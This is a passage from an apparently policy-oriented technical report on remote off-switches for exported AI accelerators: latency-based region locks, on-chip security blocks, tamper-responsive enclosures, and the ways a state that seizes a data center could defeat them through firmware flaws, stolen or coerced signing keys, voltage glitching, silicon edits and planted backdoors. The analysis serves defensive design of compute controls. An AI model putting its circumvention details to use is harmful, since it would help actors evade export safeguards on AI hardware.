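AI chips need far less care. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, a campus of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year, and the host state could leave them unreplaced with little loss of computing capacity. Cooling pumps, power supplies and network switches also break, but if Nvidia refused to send new accelerators, the campus would still take many years to run out of working chips.

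### How a chip can prove where it is

A region lock makes a chip's operation depend on its location. IAPS describes a lock that would disable a chip completely if nobody could verify where it was, and a milder one that would limit some of its capabilities, such as the speed of its links to other chips, until the owner gave an explanation. Printer manufacturers use region locks to stop cartridges from working outside the region where they were sold.

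Satellite positioning is a poor basis for such a lock even where the signal is strong, because researchers have built a device that fakes GPS signals for about $200. IAPS favors measuring delay instead. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known address, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with its own private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

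maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 200,000 × 0.010 / 2, or 1,000 kilometers. The calculation counts signing time as travel time, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometers to the limit. This makes the result less precise, but the limit is never shorter than an honest chip's true distance. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

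A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little because internet traffic can take indirect routes. For example, IAPS says a packet might travel 11,050 kilometers between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 kilometers apart. Anyone controlling the server can also delay a reply, so *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) does not accept a long delay as evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden region. IAPS proposes setting a strict time limit and treating any chip that misses it as though it might be in a forbidden location.

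Faking a quick reply is harder. An adversary could lease dark fiber, which is spare cable that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. This would fool a verifier who had allowed for ordinary internet delays, but not one who used the physical limit for fiber. Radio signals, which travel at about 300,000 kilometers a second, could beat that limit. A verifier could close this loophole by assuming the higher speed, but the 10-millisecond circle would then grow to a radius of 1,500 kilometers, and IAPS thinks perhaps more than half of the chips in permitted places might fail to prove their location. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker who extracted a chip's private key would not need a fast connection, since another device near the landmark could sign the replies.

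The method works in practice, at least roughly. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a test that used 167 landmarks to place an Nvidia V100 within 270 kilometers of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations. The researchers located a newer B200 to within 44 kilometers. Both were rented chips without the usual attestation features, so the researchers recognized each by small timing differences between its processing units. Avellar and Grunewald say a basic version already exists for the H100, and estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Nvidia's own location software, part of Fleet Intelligence, uses the same principle.

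### Chips that have not moved

Locating chips more precisely by their response times does not help when a data center campus is seized in place, because those times stay the same.

IAPS suggests that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time could reveal that someone has moved it. This method would detect a long move more easily than a short one. If the host state drove the chips to an army base 50 kilometers farther from the landmark, the round trip would lengthen by about half a millisecond, which an ordinary change in internet routing could easily hide.

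A region lock could still stop seized chips if each chip had to pass a check every few hours and the host state cut the network, because the checks would then fail. The state's obvious response would be to restore the connection to the landmarks and block everything else.

The exporter could then make the landmarks stop replying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* classifies location restrictions as mechanisms that depend on an authority's approval. Stopping a landmark's replies withholds that approval, just as refusing to issue a license does. The region lock would then work like a license that lasts a few hours, regardless of where the chip is.

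That short window would burden honest operators. A courier can bring a license to an isolated site on a storage device, but network delay has to be measured over a live connection, so a broken cable would stop every chip at the site until someone repaired the cable. The chips would also have to require signed replies from the landmarks. A system that only reports locations to the exporter does not lock the chips.

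The landmarks would have to be where the host state could not seize them. Landmarks close to a data center give the most precise results, but IAPS warns that those in an adversary's territory are easier to take over. If the only landmark within range were in the host state's capital, soldiers could seize it at the same time as the data center. If they could then make it keep signing replies, the chips would keep running.

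## Off-switches built into the chip

An off-switch in firmware depends on one check, and an attacker who defeats that check controls the whole chip. The design Petrie published in September 2025 has thousands of checks built into the silicon. Each is part of a security block, a small circuit that stops some of the chip's work unless it has recently received a valid license. The main rival design keeps a single check but seals it and the accelerator in an enclosure that detects anyone breaking in.

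### What a security block does

Each block stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block makes a new license request, as the whole chip does in one version of Petrie's firmware design. The block issues a nonce, a random 128-bit number, and checks the signature on the license that comes back. Each operation the block performs uses up one unit of the allowance, and the block stops at zero until it receives another license.

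The operation each block performs can be very simple, as long as the chip can't work without it. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that directs packets of data across the chip, sending a packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Other blocks might do additions. If some blocks have no license, the chip fails to deliver packets or complete additions, and its results are wrong.

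The chip also needs circuits to collect the nonces and hand out the licenses, but these don't have to be secure. A host state that tampered with them could stop licenses from reaching the blocks, which would only keep the chip off. The blocks also contain no secret to steal, because the factory builds in only the authorizer's public key.

As in that firmware design, cutting the power cancels every allowance, so each block needs a new license after a power failure. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the campus would need a billion licenses. The blocks' nonces would fill 16 gigabytes, which a courier could carry on a small drive. An authorizer that signed a million licenses a second would take about 17 minutes to issue them all.

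Operators of isolated data centers might object to sending out any data at all. Petrie estimates that the nonces take up about 10 kilobytes per chip, though 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Petrie also acknowledges that customers may fear someone could use this channel to leak their data.

### Why many blocks favor the defender

Petrie argues that many independent blocks give the defender the advantage, because an attacker has to succeed thousands of times on the same chip without breaking it. In computer security, the attacker usually has the advantage, since the defender has to stop every attack and a single success is enough to defeat it.

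An attacker who could bypass one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of bypassing 10,000 blocks (0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times). Petrie also proposes placing each block's security transistors right beside the ones that do its useful work, which would make each attempt riskier.

An attacker may not have to bypass every block, however. Petrie says in one place that an attacker would have to bypass all of them and in another that a majority would be enough. The number depends largely on where the blocks are. If each block controls its own group of arithmetic units, bypassing half of them might give the attacker the use of half the chip, provided that software could avoid the other half. If the blocks control routes that all data must take, a few working blocks could ruin every calculation. Petrie wants auditors to check that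 every route passes through several blocks, since an attacker could otherwise write programs that use only unprotected routes.

The calculation also assumes that each bypass is a separate problem. A design flaw in one block would be present in all 10,000 copies, and anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could license the whole chip without altering any circuits. To address these risks, Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip and using different keys for different batches.

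### Half a percent of an H100

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact design for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, that needs about 9,000 logic gates. At the usual four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator is tiny by comparison, at perhaps 70 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks is:

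10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once designers add circuits to detect voltage glitches and to stop attackers from deducing secrets from a block's power use. Protecting secrets matters less for Petrie's main design, because checking a signature requires no secret. Even if each block needed 200,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

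The added design work may be a bigger drawback than the space the extra circuits take up. Petrie concedes that fitting thousands of them into a chip could complicate its layout, and that a flaw in those circuits could stop an honest customer's chip from working.

His paper contains one arithmetic slip. To show that nonces are very unlikely to repeat, he estimates how many licenses the authorizer might issue, assuming 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses per block per day for five years. He gets 36 × 10¹², but the product is 3.65 × 10¹², about a tenth as many. The chance that a new nonce matches an old license is therefore about 10⁻²⁶ instead of his 10⁻²⁵. Both chances are negligible, and his original figure would be about right with 10,000 blocks per chip.

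### Blocks with different weaknesses

Petrie outlines three other kinds of block, each of which avoids something the main design relies on.

The first uses no random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a random number generator works properly. Its nonce combines the block's ID with a count of the licenses the block has used. The block keeps count with antifuses, which are links that stay disconnected until a high voltage permanently connects them. That voltage comes from outside the block, so an attacker who disabled the source might stop the count from advancing and reuse a license.

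Another kind avoids public-key signatures, which quantum computers might one day forge. Instead, the block and the authorizer share a secret 256-bit key. An attacker could try to extract this key, so Petrie recommends a different one for each block. The authorizer would then have to store a billion keys for the campus.

The last kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 of those bits, and a valid license must list them correctly. Every license therefore reveals up to 50 bits to anyone who records it, so Petrie would issue these licenses monthly instead of daily. He allows for about 100 licenses over five years, including some for restarts.

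By then, someone who had recorded every license might know 5,000 of the bits. For a new request, they would know about 25 of the 50 and have to guess the rest, which leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block takes a second to process each guess, trying them all would take about a year and yield a single month's license. After a block's first year, the same person would know at most 1,000 bits and have to guess about 45 of the 50, which could take more than a million years. A host state could exploit this weakness only if someone, such as a local partner, had been recording licenses before the seizure.

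### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The alternative is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, designed mainly to let states verify each other's compliance with AI agreements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator and can enforce rules on its use, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and accelerator from tampering.

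In the version they consider most robust, which they call an interlock, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. If the processor went too long without a license, it could close that path, cutting off the accelerator. Each license could also require a minimum firmware version, which would solve a problem with firmware lockout. A host state could still reject an update, but its chips would stop when their licenses ran out.

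The guarantee processor could be part of the accelerator or a separate component. Petrie and Aarne see particular promise in the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data center, because companies other than the chipmaker can build one, as Amazon already does. But a separate part is easier to disconnect than one inside the chip, so this design depends more on the enclosure.

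The enclosure could surround a single chip, a server tray, a whole rack or even an entire data center. It has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for each Nvidia B200, without leaving gaps that an attacker could reach through. For air-cooled chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct view inside. For liquid-cooled chips, a closed loop of coolant could transfer its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

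Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but breaking into one gives access to more chips, and failed chips are harder to replace. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, more than a quarter of racks with 72 accelerators would lose at least one each year. The operator could install spare accelerators and leave the failed ones in place. Otherwise, someone would need permission to open the rack, and the enclosure would have to distinguish a repair from an attack.

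### What happens when someone opens it

A tamper-evident enclosure or seal would be of little use after a seizure. The exporter would need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects an intrusion and acts on it on its own.

A fine mesh of conductors embedded in the walls can detect an intrusion, because its electrical resistance changes if someone drills through. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps them running when the main power is off.

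The enclosure can respond to tampering by erasing the chip's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign attestations. This protects a company's data and prevents the chip from passing as an untampered one. But a host state with its own data and models doesn't need those secrets, and the chip might still compute without them. Designers could make the chip depend on something the enclosure erases, such as an encryption key for its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could unlock every chip with one unencrypted copy of that firmware, which a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak.

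The more drastic response is to destroy the accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do so:

- Large capacitors, charged during normal use, could discharge into critical parts of the chip. Engineers could add these to existing designs.
- The enclosure could trigger thousands or millions of antifuses throughout the chip, so that its circuits no longer worked. The chipmaker would have to design these in from the start.
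- A small electrical pulse could ignite nanothermite, a material that burns at intense heat, on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

If false alarms caused one accelerator in 1,000 to destroy itself each year, the campus would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $6 million at the price implied by xAI's reported purchase.

None of these responses lets the exporter destroy the chips on command. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If the host state leaves the enclosures closed, the chips keep running until their licenses expire. The expiring license therefore remains the off-switch, and the enclosure is meant to stop the host state from removing it.

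The same work suggests that export rules could require tamper responses as a precaution against "an untrusted jurisdiction seizing chips". It also describes a makeshift early version, in which ordinary sensors and cameras would detect unauthorized access and the system would erase the code it needs to start.

### Thousands of blocks or one enclosure

Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of blocks spread across a chip's surface, but considers the enclosure's lone guarantee processor a single point of failure. A host state that got past the enclosure and disabled the processor would have a normal accelerator, or a whole rack of them. With security blocks, it would have to repeat the work on every chip, unless it found a flaw that all the blocks shared. The blocks are therefore better suited to deterring seizure. The two designs can also be combined, and Petrie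 lists enclosures among the ways to protect his blocks.

The blocks should slow the chip less, since designers can put them where signals have time to spare, although nobody has published measurements. A guarantee processor with an interlock has to keep up with all the data passing through it, and may also have to encrypt what leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for an H100 as a share of its computing power:

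| Data to encrypt | Rate | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | 0.5% |
| Traffic over NVLink, the fast links between nearby accelerators | 900 gigabytes a second | 3% |
| All traffic to and from the chip's main memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | 11% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. The estimates also leave out any delay the interlock adds. Ansari calls the overall performance loss an open engineering question.

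FlexHEG is easier for outsiders to inspect than security blocks are. A guarantee processor can be small, and its maker can publish its whole design without revealing how the accelerator works. Inspectors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors, each from a different manufacturer, and accepting any result that two of them agree on. Security blocks are also simple, but an auditor would need the accelerator's confidential layout to check that the blocks control every route and do nothing else.

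A host state deciding whether to buy the chips would care about this as much as the exporter would. In a talk on his original concept, the researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) said that a flexHEG must be trustworthy to its owner and never become a tool for covert surveillance, whatever updates it later receives.

### How far the work has got

Ansari's "requires R&D" rating corresponds to level 2 or 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. He also calls remote disablement politically "speculative" because states may see it as a threat to their sovereignty.

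Most of the publicly known funding is small for the chip industry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants from a round of about $4.1 million, including $1.2 million for the engineering firm Amodo Design and $461,000 for the startup TamperSec. In a recruitment post for TamperSec, Jonathan H describes its product as an enclosure that would stop attackers from modifying AI chips or disabling their governance mechanisms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites new work by a researcher named Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators.

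In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered a further $2 million to $10 million. It invited prototypes of offline licensing, preferably for current Nvidia hardware, and enclosures that could fit existing accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne report that one flexHEG prototype exists. It takes detailed measurements of power use, which could help show what an accelerator is doing but would not stop it. Petrie and Aarne also describe a larger program, costing $10 million to $100 million, to produce a working flexHEG for leading accelerators. Its priorities are wrong for a seizure, because the first project is a tamper-evident enclosure that data centers could use within one to three years. An enclosure able to withstand an openly hostile state might become a separate project if a promising approach emerged.

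### Which campuses could have such chips

The available timelines all start when a chipmaker or a major program begins serious work. The CNAS estimate, as Ansari reports it, is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading accelerator designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They think deployment could take two to four years if flexHEG turned out to be easy to add to existing hardware.

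No chipmaker is publicly known to have started on either design. If one had begun in December 2026, the estimates would give these dates:

| Approach | First available | Older chips largely displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch in the chip (CNAS estimate) | 2028–2030 | 2032–2034 |
| FlexHEG built into accelerators (Petrie and Aarne) | 2027–2030 | 2030–2034 |
| FlexHEG added to existing hardware (Petrie and Aarne) | 2028–2030 | Not estimated |

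The earliest dates look optimistic. Petrie and Aarne had hoped to have flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centers planned for 2025 to 2030. But they cite reports that Nvidia takes about three years to bring a major change in chip architecture from design to release, which would put the release in late 2029.

The dates in the last column matter less for deterring a seizure. An international agreement would need most of the world's advanced chips to have the mechanism, but an exporter worried about one campus could insist that it receive only new chips. The campus could be fully protected as soon as enough of them were available.

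Campuses receiving their accelerators in 2026 and 2027 will almost certainly get chips with neither design. Those filling up in 2028 might have them if a chipmaker started immediately and met the most optimistic schedule, but 2029 or 2030 is more realistic. A campus built in stages, like the one in Abu Dhabi, could receive protected chips in later deliveries, but the host state would still have the unprotected ones from earlier stages. Protected chips could also replace old ones as they wear out. If accelerators last about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues estimate, those installed in late 2026 will be due for replacement around the end of 2029. Until then, an exporter that wants an off-switch on these campuses will have to rely on firmware, or on an enclosure the operator agrees to add later.

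## What a host state could do with the chips in its possession

A government that has seized a campus can study its 100,000 chips in its own laboratories for as long as it likes. It could look for a flaw in the signed firmware, obtain a signing key, interfere with the parts that count usage or halt the chip, alter the silicon, or ask another state for help. Some of these approaches would unlock every chip on the campus as soon as they worked, while others would have to be repeated for each chip.

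### One chip at a time or all at once

*Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) explains the difference with door locks. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door. An electronic hotel lock may have a design flaw that lets an attacker make a key card that opens every room, and anyone who has the attacker's software can do the same. Schneier calls this a class break because it defeats a whole class of systems.

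Suppose freeing one chip takes 8 hours of work and the host state has 50 workstations running day and night. Both figures are assumptions, and nobody has published a measured time for any of these designs. Freeing all 100,000 chips on the campus would then take 16,000 hours, or about 1.8 years. If the license-signing key leaked, the state could skip this work by signing its own licenses, and could restart the chips as fast as it could load them.

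The table applies the same 50 workstations to other obstacles. The working times are again invented, and every attempt is assumed to succeed.

| Obstacle | Assumed work | Time to free 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One physical change to each chip | 8 hours a chip | 1.8 years |
| An enclosure around each rack of 72 chips | 8 hours a rack | 9 days |
| 10,000 security blocks in each chip | 1 minute a block | 38 years |
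| Licensing, after the license key leaks | None per chip | The time it takes to load licenses |

A state willing to pay for 500 workstations could finish the first job in 67 days. It would also benefit before the job was done, since even 50 workstations would yield 150 working chips a day, or 4,500 in the first month.

According to Petrie and Aarne, such an operation is limited mainly by how often modifications succeed, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each modification takes. A large campus helps with the success rate, because the state's engineers can ruin chips while they learn and still have most of them left. If they ruined 1,000 chips in practice, the state would lose 1% of the campus's chips, whereas a smuggler with 2,400 chips would lose more than 40%.

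Slow work on a single chip can also lead to a class break. If engineers extract a secret that all the chips share, or find a flaw in the circuit design, they may be able to unlock the rest without opening them.

### An attacker with nothing to hide

The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design are meant mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. His more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks the chips openly. He says such a state might already have tools for physical attacks, know of secret weaknesses in cryptography, and be involved in designing or manufacturing the chips.

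A billion dollars spread over the campus is $10,000 per chip, about a sixth of what xAI's reported budget implies for an H100. A host state could spend several times that per chip and still pay less than the chips originally cost, although it would regain the use of them late and they would be partly worn.

Secrecy also limits how many people can work on an attack. Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knew might report it. They think a state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one breaking it openly might use thousands. After an open seizure, the host state could advertise for foreign engineers and run its laboratories in shifts.

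Seizing the chips openly removes one constraint on a host state, but some states would still struggle to use that freedom. A rich country with a new data center may have hardly any engineers who have worked on advanced chips, a shortage that money would take time to fix. Export controls could also keep it from buying the best equipment.

### Flaws in the signed firmware

To look for a firmware flaw, the host state needs skilled programmers, a copy of the firmware and some chips for testing. The firmware and chips are already at the campus. The search doesn't damage anything, and the state could probably use software to apply a successful method to every chip.

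Firmware licensing is the most vulnerable design, since a flaw in the code that starts the chip or checks its licenses could let the state run its own code. The guarantee processor in a flexHEG also runs firmware, so it could have similar flaws. Security blocks use fixed circuits for their checks, so a firmware flaw elsewhere on the chip wouldn't unlock them, although a logic error in the blocks themselves might.

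Chipmakers already try to keep such flaws out. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which manage the chip and can access everything in it. Nvidia appears to have used mathematical proof to check that the security code on these processors meets its specification (formal verification). This is a strong defense against programming errors, but it doesn't protect against errors in the specification or against someone physically disturbing the processor while it runs the code.

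If a firmware release contains a flaw, the chipmaker can release a fix, but a host state would refuse to install it. Petrie warned in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) that one bad release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners never updated further. Each fix the chipmaker released for identical chips elsewhere could also show the host state where to look for a flaw that the seized chips still had.

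A deadline for updates, such as the three months that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives as an example, would ensure that the firmware on a seized campus was fairly recent and free of many known flaws. But a chip that had missed its deadline would still have to run enough firmware to accept an update, and engineers could keep searching that part for new flaws.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest making chips in many different designs, so that a flaw in one design would affect only a fraction of chips. They also note that each new generation can fix the flaws of the last, which forces attackers to start again. Neither would help much on a campus of identical chips bought in one order, unless the chipmaker varied the security features within that order.

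### Stolen and coerced keys

The authorizer signs licenses with one private key, and the chipmaker signs firmware with another. Someone with the chipmaker's key could sign firmware that does not require a license.

The chips contain only public keys, so soldiers who seized the campus would not find either of the matching private keys there. To get them, the host state would need spies, hackers or leverage over someone with access. It might not need to steal the firmware key, because, as Petrie points out, an employee of the chipmaker could add a hidden weakness to the firmware or have a modified version signed. An employee with family in the host state could be vulnerable to pressure to do so.

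A stolen license key would defeat every licensing design, including security blocks. A stolen firmware key would defeat firmware licensing but not security blocks, which don't rely on the firmware to decide whether a license is valid.

Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each license. He also proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a stolen key. If the campus's chips came from ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only 10,000 of them. However, the authorizer would have to store the ten keys separately, or a thief might take them all at once.

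An exporter that discovered the theft of its private key before a seizure could replace the matching public key in the chips' firmware through an update. After the seizure, it couldn't make the host state install that update. If the chips used security blocks, the exporter couldn't replace the public key at either time, because the factory builds it into the circuits.

### The meter and the halt

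A state could try to make a license last forever without touching the firmware or keys. Petrie identifies three weak points in his firmware design. Someone might stop the chip from recording its work accurately, avoid the check of work done against work allowed, or disable the halt that should follow when the chip exceeds its allowance.

He calls the first difficult to prevent in general, and his main defense is comparing several meter readings, as described earlier. For the second, he would tie the comparison to operations that the chip must perform often and that are hard to disable. He has no general answer to the third, because the defense would depend on how the chipmaker built the halt.

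The counters in today's chips are a poor basis for a meter. Ansari notes that their designers intended them for debugging and that firmware can access them, and he rates such a meter the weakest of three designs against a hostile user.

A host state that attacked the meter by changing a signal wire would have to repeat the work on every chip, whereas a way of writing programs that avoided the check would work on all of them. Security blocks are much stronger against such attacks because each contains its own meter beside the circuits it controls. Petrie also suggests giving a block more than one counter, so that changing one circuit wouldn't be enough.

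A host state could also attack a chip without altering its silicon. Briefly disturbing the power supply can make a failed signature check appear to succeed, and Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. Ansari thinks well-funded non-state groups could do it with commercial tools. The attack usually has to be carried out on each device separately, but that may be quick. Designers can add circuits that detect the disturbance and cancel the license. If a chip has thousands of blocks that check the license, designers can also randomize when the checks happen, so that no single disturbance affects them all.

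### Altering the silicon

Engineers can edit a finished chip with a focused ion beam, which removes or deposits tiny amounts of material. O'Gara and colleagues report that these machines and the electron microscopes used to examine chips are becoming cheaper. Governments can't easily suppress the methods, because chipmakers need them to find faults in their own products.

Newer chips are harder to edit in some ways. Current AI accelerators are made with processes below 7 nanometers, and Petrie says the features of such chips are too fine for the most common ion-beam tools. Newer chips also have more layers of wiring, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and reach.

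Ansari accepts that states with specialist laboratories can edit individual chips, but considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit thousands. That seems right for a chip with 10,000 security blocks, but is less certain for a chip with one vital check. If each workstation cost $5 million including staff and supplies (another invented figure), 500 would cost $2.5 billion, well under half of xAI's reported budget. Whether the operation is plausible then depends on how many hours each chip takes and how many chips are ruined, neither of which is known.

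Physical modification of processors can become factory work when it is profitable enough. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Those conversions involved moving whole components, which is far easier than editing circuits inside a chip. To defend against them, O'Gara and colleagues suggest components that check one another's identities and will not work in a new combination.

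Today's accelerators have little protection against physical attack. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

An enclosure could make the work slower and riskier. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost for each device is hard to estimate.

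The unknown cost of defeating an enclosure matters a great deal when each one protects 72 chips. The campus would have about 1,400 racks, so even at $1 million a rack, defeating all the enclosures would cost only $1.4 billion. If a failed attempt destroyed the chips inside, the state would find it harder to learn by trial and error, since each mistake could destroy 72 accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend protections that monitor and trigger one another, which would prevent an attacker from studying each one separately.

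### Help from another state

A host state without its own chip industry might seek help from a state that has laboratories, experienced engineers and perhaps years of work on the same model of chip. That partner could supply a finished method for bypassing the controls. It might already know of a firmware flaw, have stolen a key, or be able to break a widely used signature scheme.

The most damaging help would be a backdoor the partner planted before the chips left the factory. Ansari regards this as a more serious threat from states than physical editing, because a change made during design, packaging or manufacture would be present throughout a production run. Such a backdoor threatens every design, including security blocks and enclosures. As a defense, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with it. O'Gara and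 colleagues warn that complexity makes a chip hard to attack but also makes a backdoor hard to find.

The partner would have reasons to refuse. Using a secret flaw to restart 100,000 chips would reveal it, and the chipmaker would try to remove it from later products. A state that was saving the flaw for its own use, perhaps against chips in its rivals' data centers, might decide that restarting the host state's campus wasn't worth losing it. The partner could instead offer laboratory time, which would reveal less but leave the host state to work on the chips one at a time.

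### Why evidence of tampering is not enough

Ansari divides attackers into three groups to argue for hardware that reveals tampering rather than resisting it absolutely. Companies trying to avoid license fees or reporting rules will mostly attack software, and existing protections can make that cost more than compliance. Well-funded groups outside government can attack some chips physically, and the aim is again to make the attack not worthwhile. States can get into almost any individual chip, so against them he would settle for hardware that records the intrusion.

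A state that tampered with its chips would risk discovery through an inspection, a microscopic examination of sample chips, or a mismatch in the chip register. The consequences might deter it even though nothing physically prevented the tampering. CNAS likewise recommends tamper evidence as the next step for export controls, where occasional inspections are possible, and full tamper-proofing later.

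The threat of exposure does not deter a government that has openly seized a campus and presumably accepted the sanctions that will follow. At that point, only protections that keep the chips from working still matter. Seals would be more useful before a seizure. An inspector who found a few accelerators opened or missing might conclude that the host state or a local partner was learning how to unlock them. The exporter could then shorten the licenses or delay the next shipment.

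### How commercial locks have fared

In 2021 Nvidia began limiting how fast some of its consumer graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. It soon released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit from one model. By May 2022, independent mining programs had restored full speed on the limited cards. This was a class break, because owners only had to download the software, and its developers had far fewer resources than a state.

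The limiter was easier to defeat than a license check would be, because it allowed other kinds of work, and the forbidden kind could be disguised as one of them. Still, the limiter made Petrie optimistic that Nvidia could build a license check quickly, and it also suggests that such a check might not last long.

In early 2022 a criminal group that had broken into Nvidia's network demanded that the company remove the limiter. The group leaked certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and other criminals used them to make malware look legitimate. The certificates were not the keys that sign the firmware on Nvidia's chips, but the episode shows that restricting hardware can give people a motive to attack its maker.

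In Poland, trains built by Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired outside engineers, who got the trains running and reported in 2023 that the software contained hidden locks. Some appeared to work as a kind of region lock, activating when a train had spent time at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied installing them. Much like a host state's engineers, the outside engineers had physical access and time but no help from the manufacturer, though the locks seem to have relied more on concealment than on strong protection.

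In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine commercial confidential computing, which is supposed to protect data even from whoever runs the machine.

None of these products was built to withstand a government, so their failure doesn't prove that a purpose-built off-switch would fail. The highly rated enclosures are a more encouraging precedent, but they protect small cryptographic devices, and a state that had broken one would have good reason to keep it secret.

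### Cheaper flaw-finding in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems can find software flaws quickly and cheaply, so a shortage of expert programmers is less of an obstacle for a host state. The state could use openly available models that no foreign company can withdraw. If the seized chips' licenses had a week left, it could even use the chips to search for flaws in their own firmware.

The chipmaker has the same tools, and it can search for flaws first, with the full source code and design documents, and fix what it finds before the chips leave the factory. AI could also help it produce the proofs needed for formal verification. A license check small enough to verify completely might have very few flaws left to find.

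The chipmaker can no longer update a chip's firmware once the chip is seized, while the host state's tools for attacking it keep improving. Firmware that withstood every AI system of 2026 would also have to withstand those of 2027 and 2028 without another update. An exporter relying on firmware alone should therefore expect it to delay a capable state for an unknown period, and not count on it for the remaining life of the chips.

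AI helps less with attacks on the silicon itself. It can help engineers locate circuits, plan edits and automate their equipment. O'Gara and colleagues note that machine learning has already defeated some established defenses against extracting secrets from a chip's power use and other emissions. However, the main security-block design stores no secrets on the chip, and engineers would still have to make thousands of delicate changes to each accelerator, even with a better plan.

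If the blocks contained a logical mistake, AI might find it, and the chipmaker could never correct it in chips already made. That is a good reason to keep the blocks simple, use several independent designs, and have AI systems search them for mistakes before manufacture. AI-assisted hackers could also attack the authorizer's computers, and if they stole a license key, the security of the chip hardware would no longer matter.

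## Who holds the keys and who decides

Under every licensing design, someone must decide whether to sign the next license. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent vote on whether it keeps running, and treats whoever holds the license-signing key as the governing authority. For a campus abroad, the key holder could be the operator, the chipmaker, the exporting government or a group whose members must agree.

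### The possible authorizers

The operator would be the first to know of a seizure, because it has staff and cameras on site. It would also be the easiest to pressure. The host state could detain its employees, or offer to return the campus if the operator kept issuing licenses, and an operator hoping to recover $6 billion worth of chips might do so during negotiations. A host would therefore probably accept the operator as key holder more readily than a foreign government, though it might still worry that the operator would withhold licenses in a dispute over electricity prices. The key would have to be kept abroad, or soldiers could seize it along with the campus.

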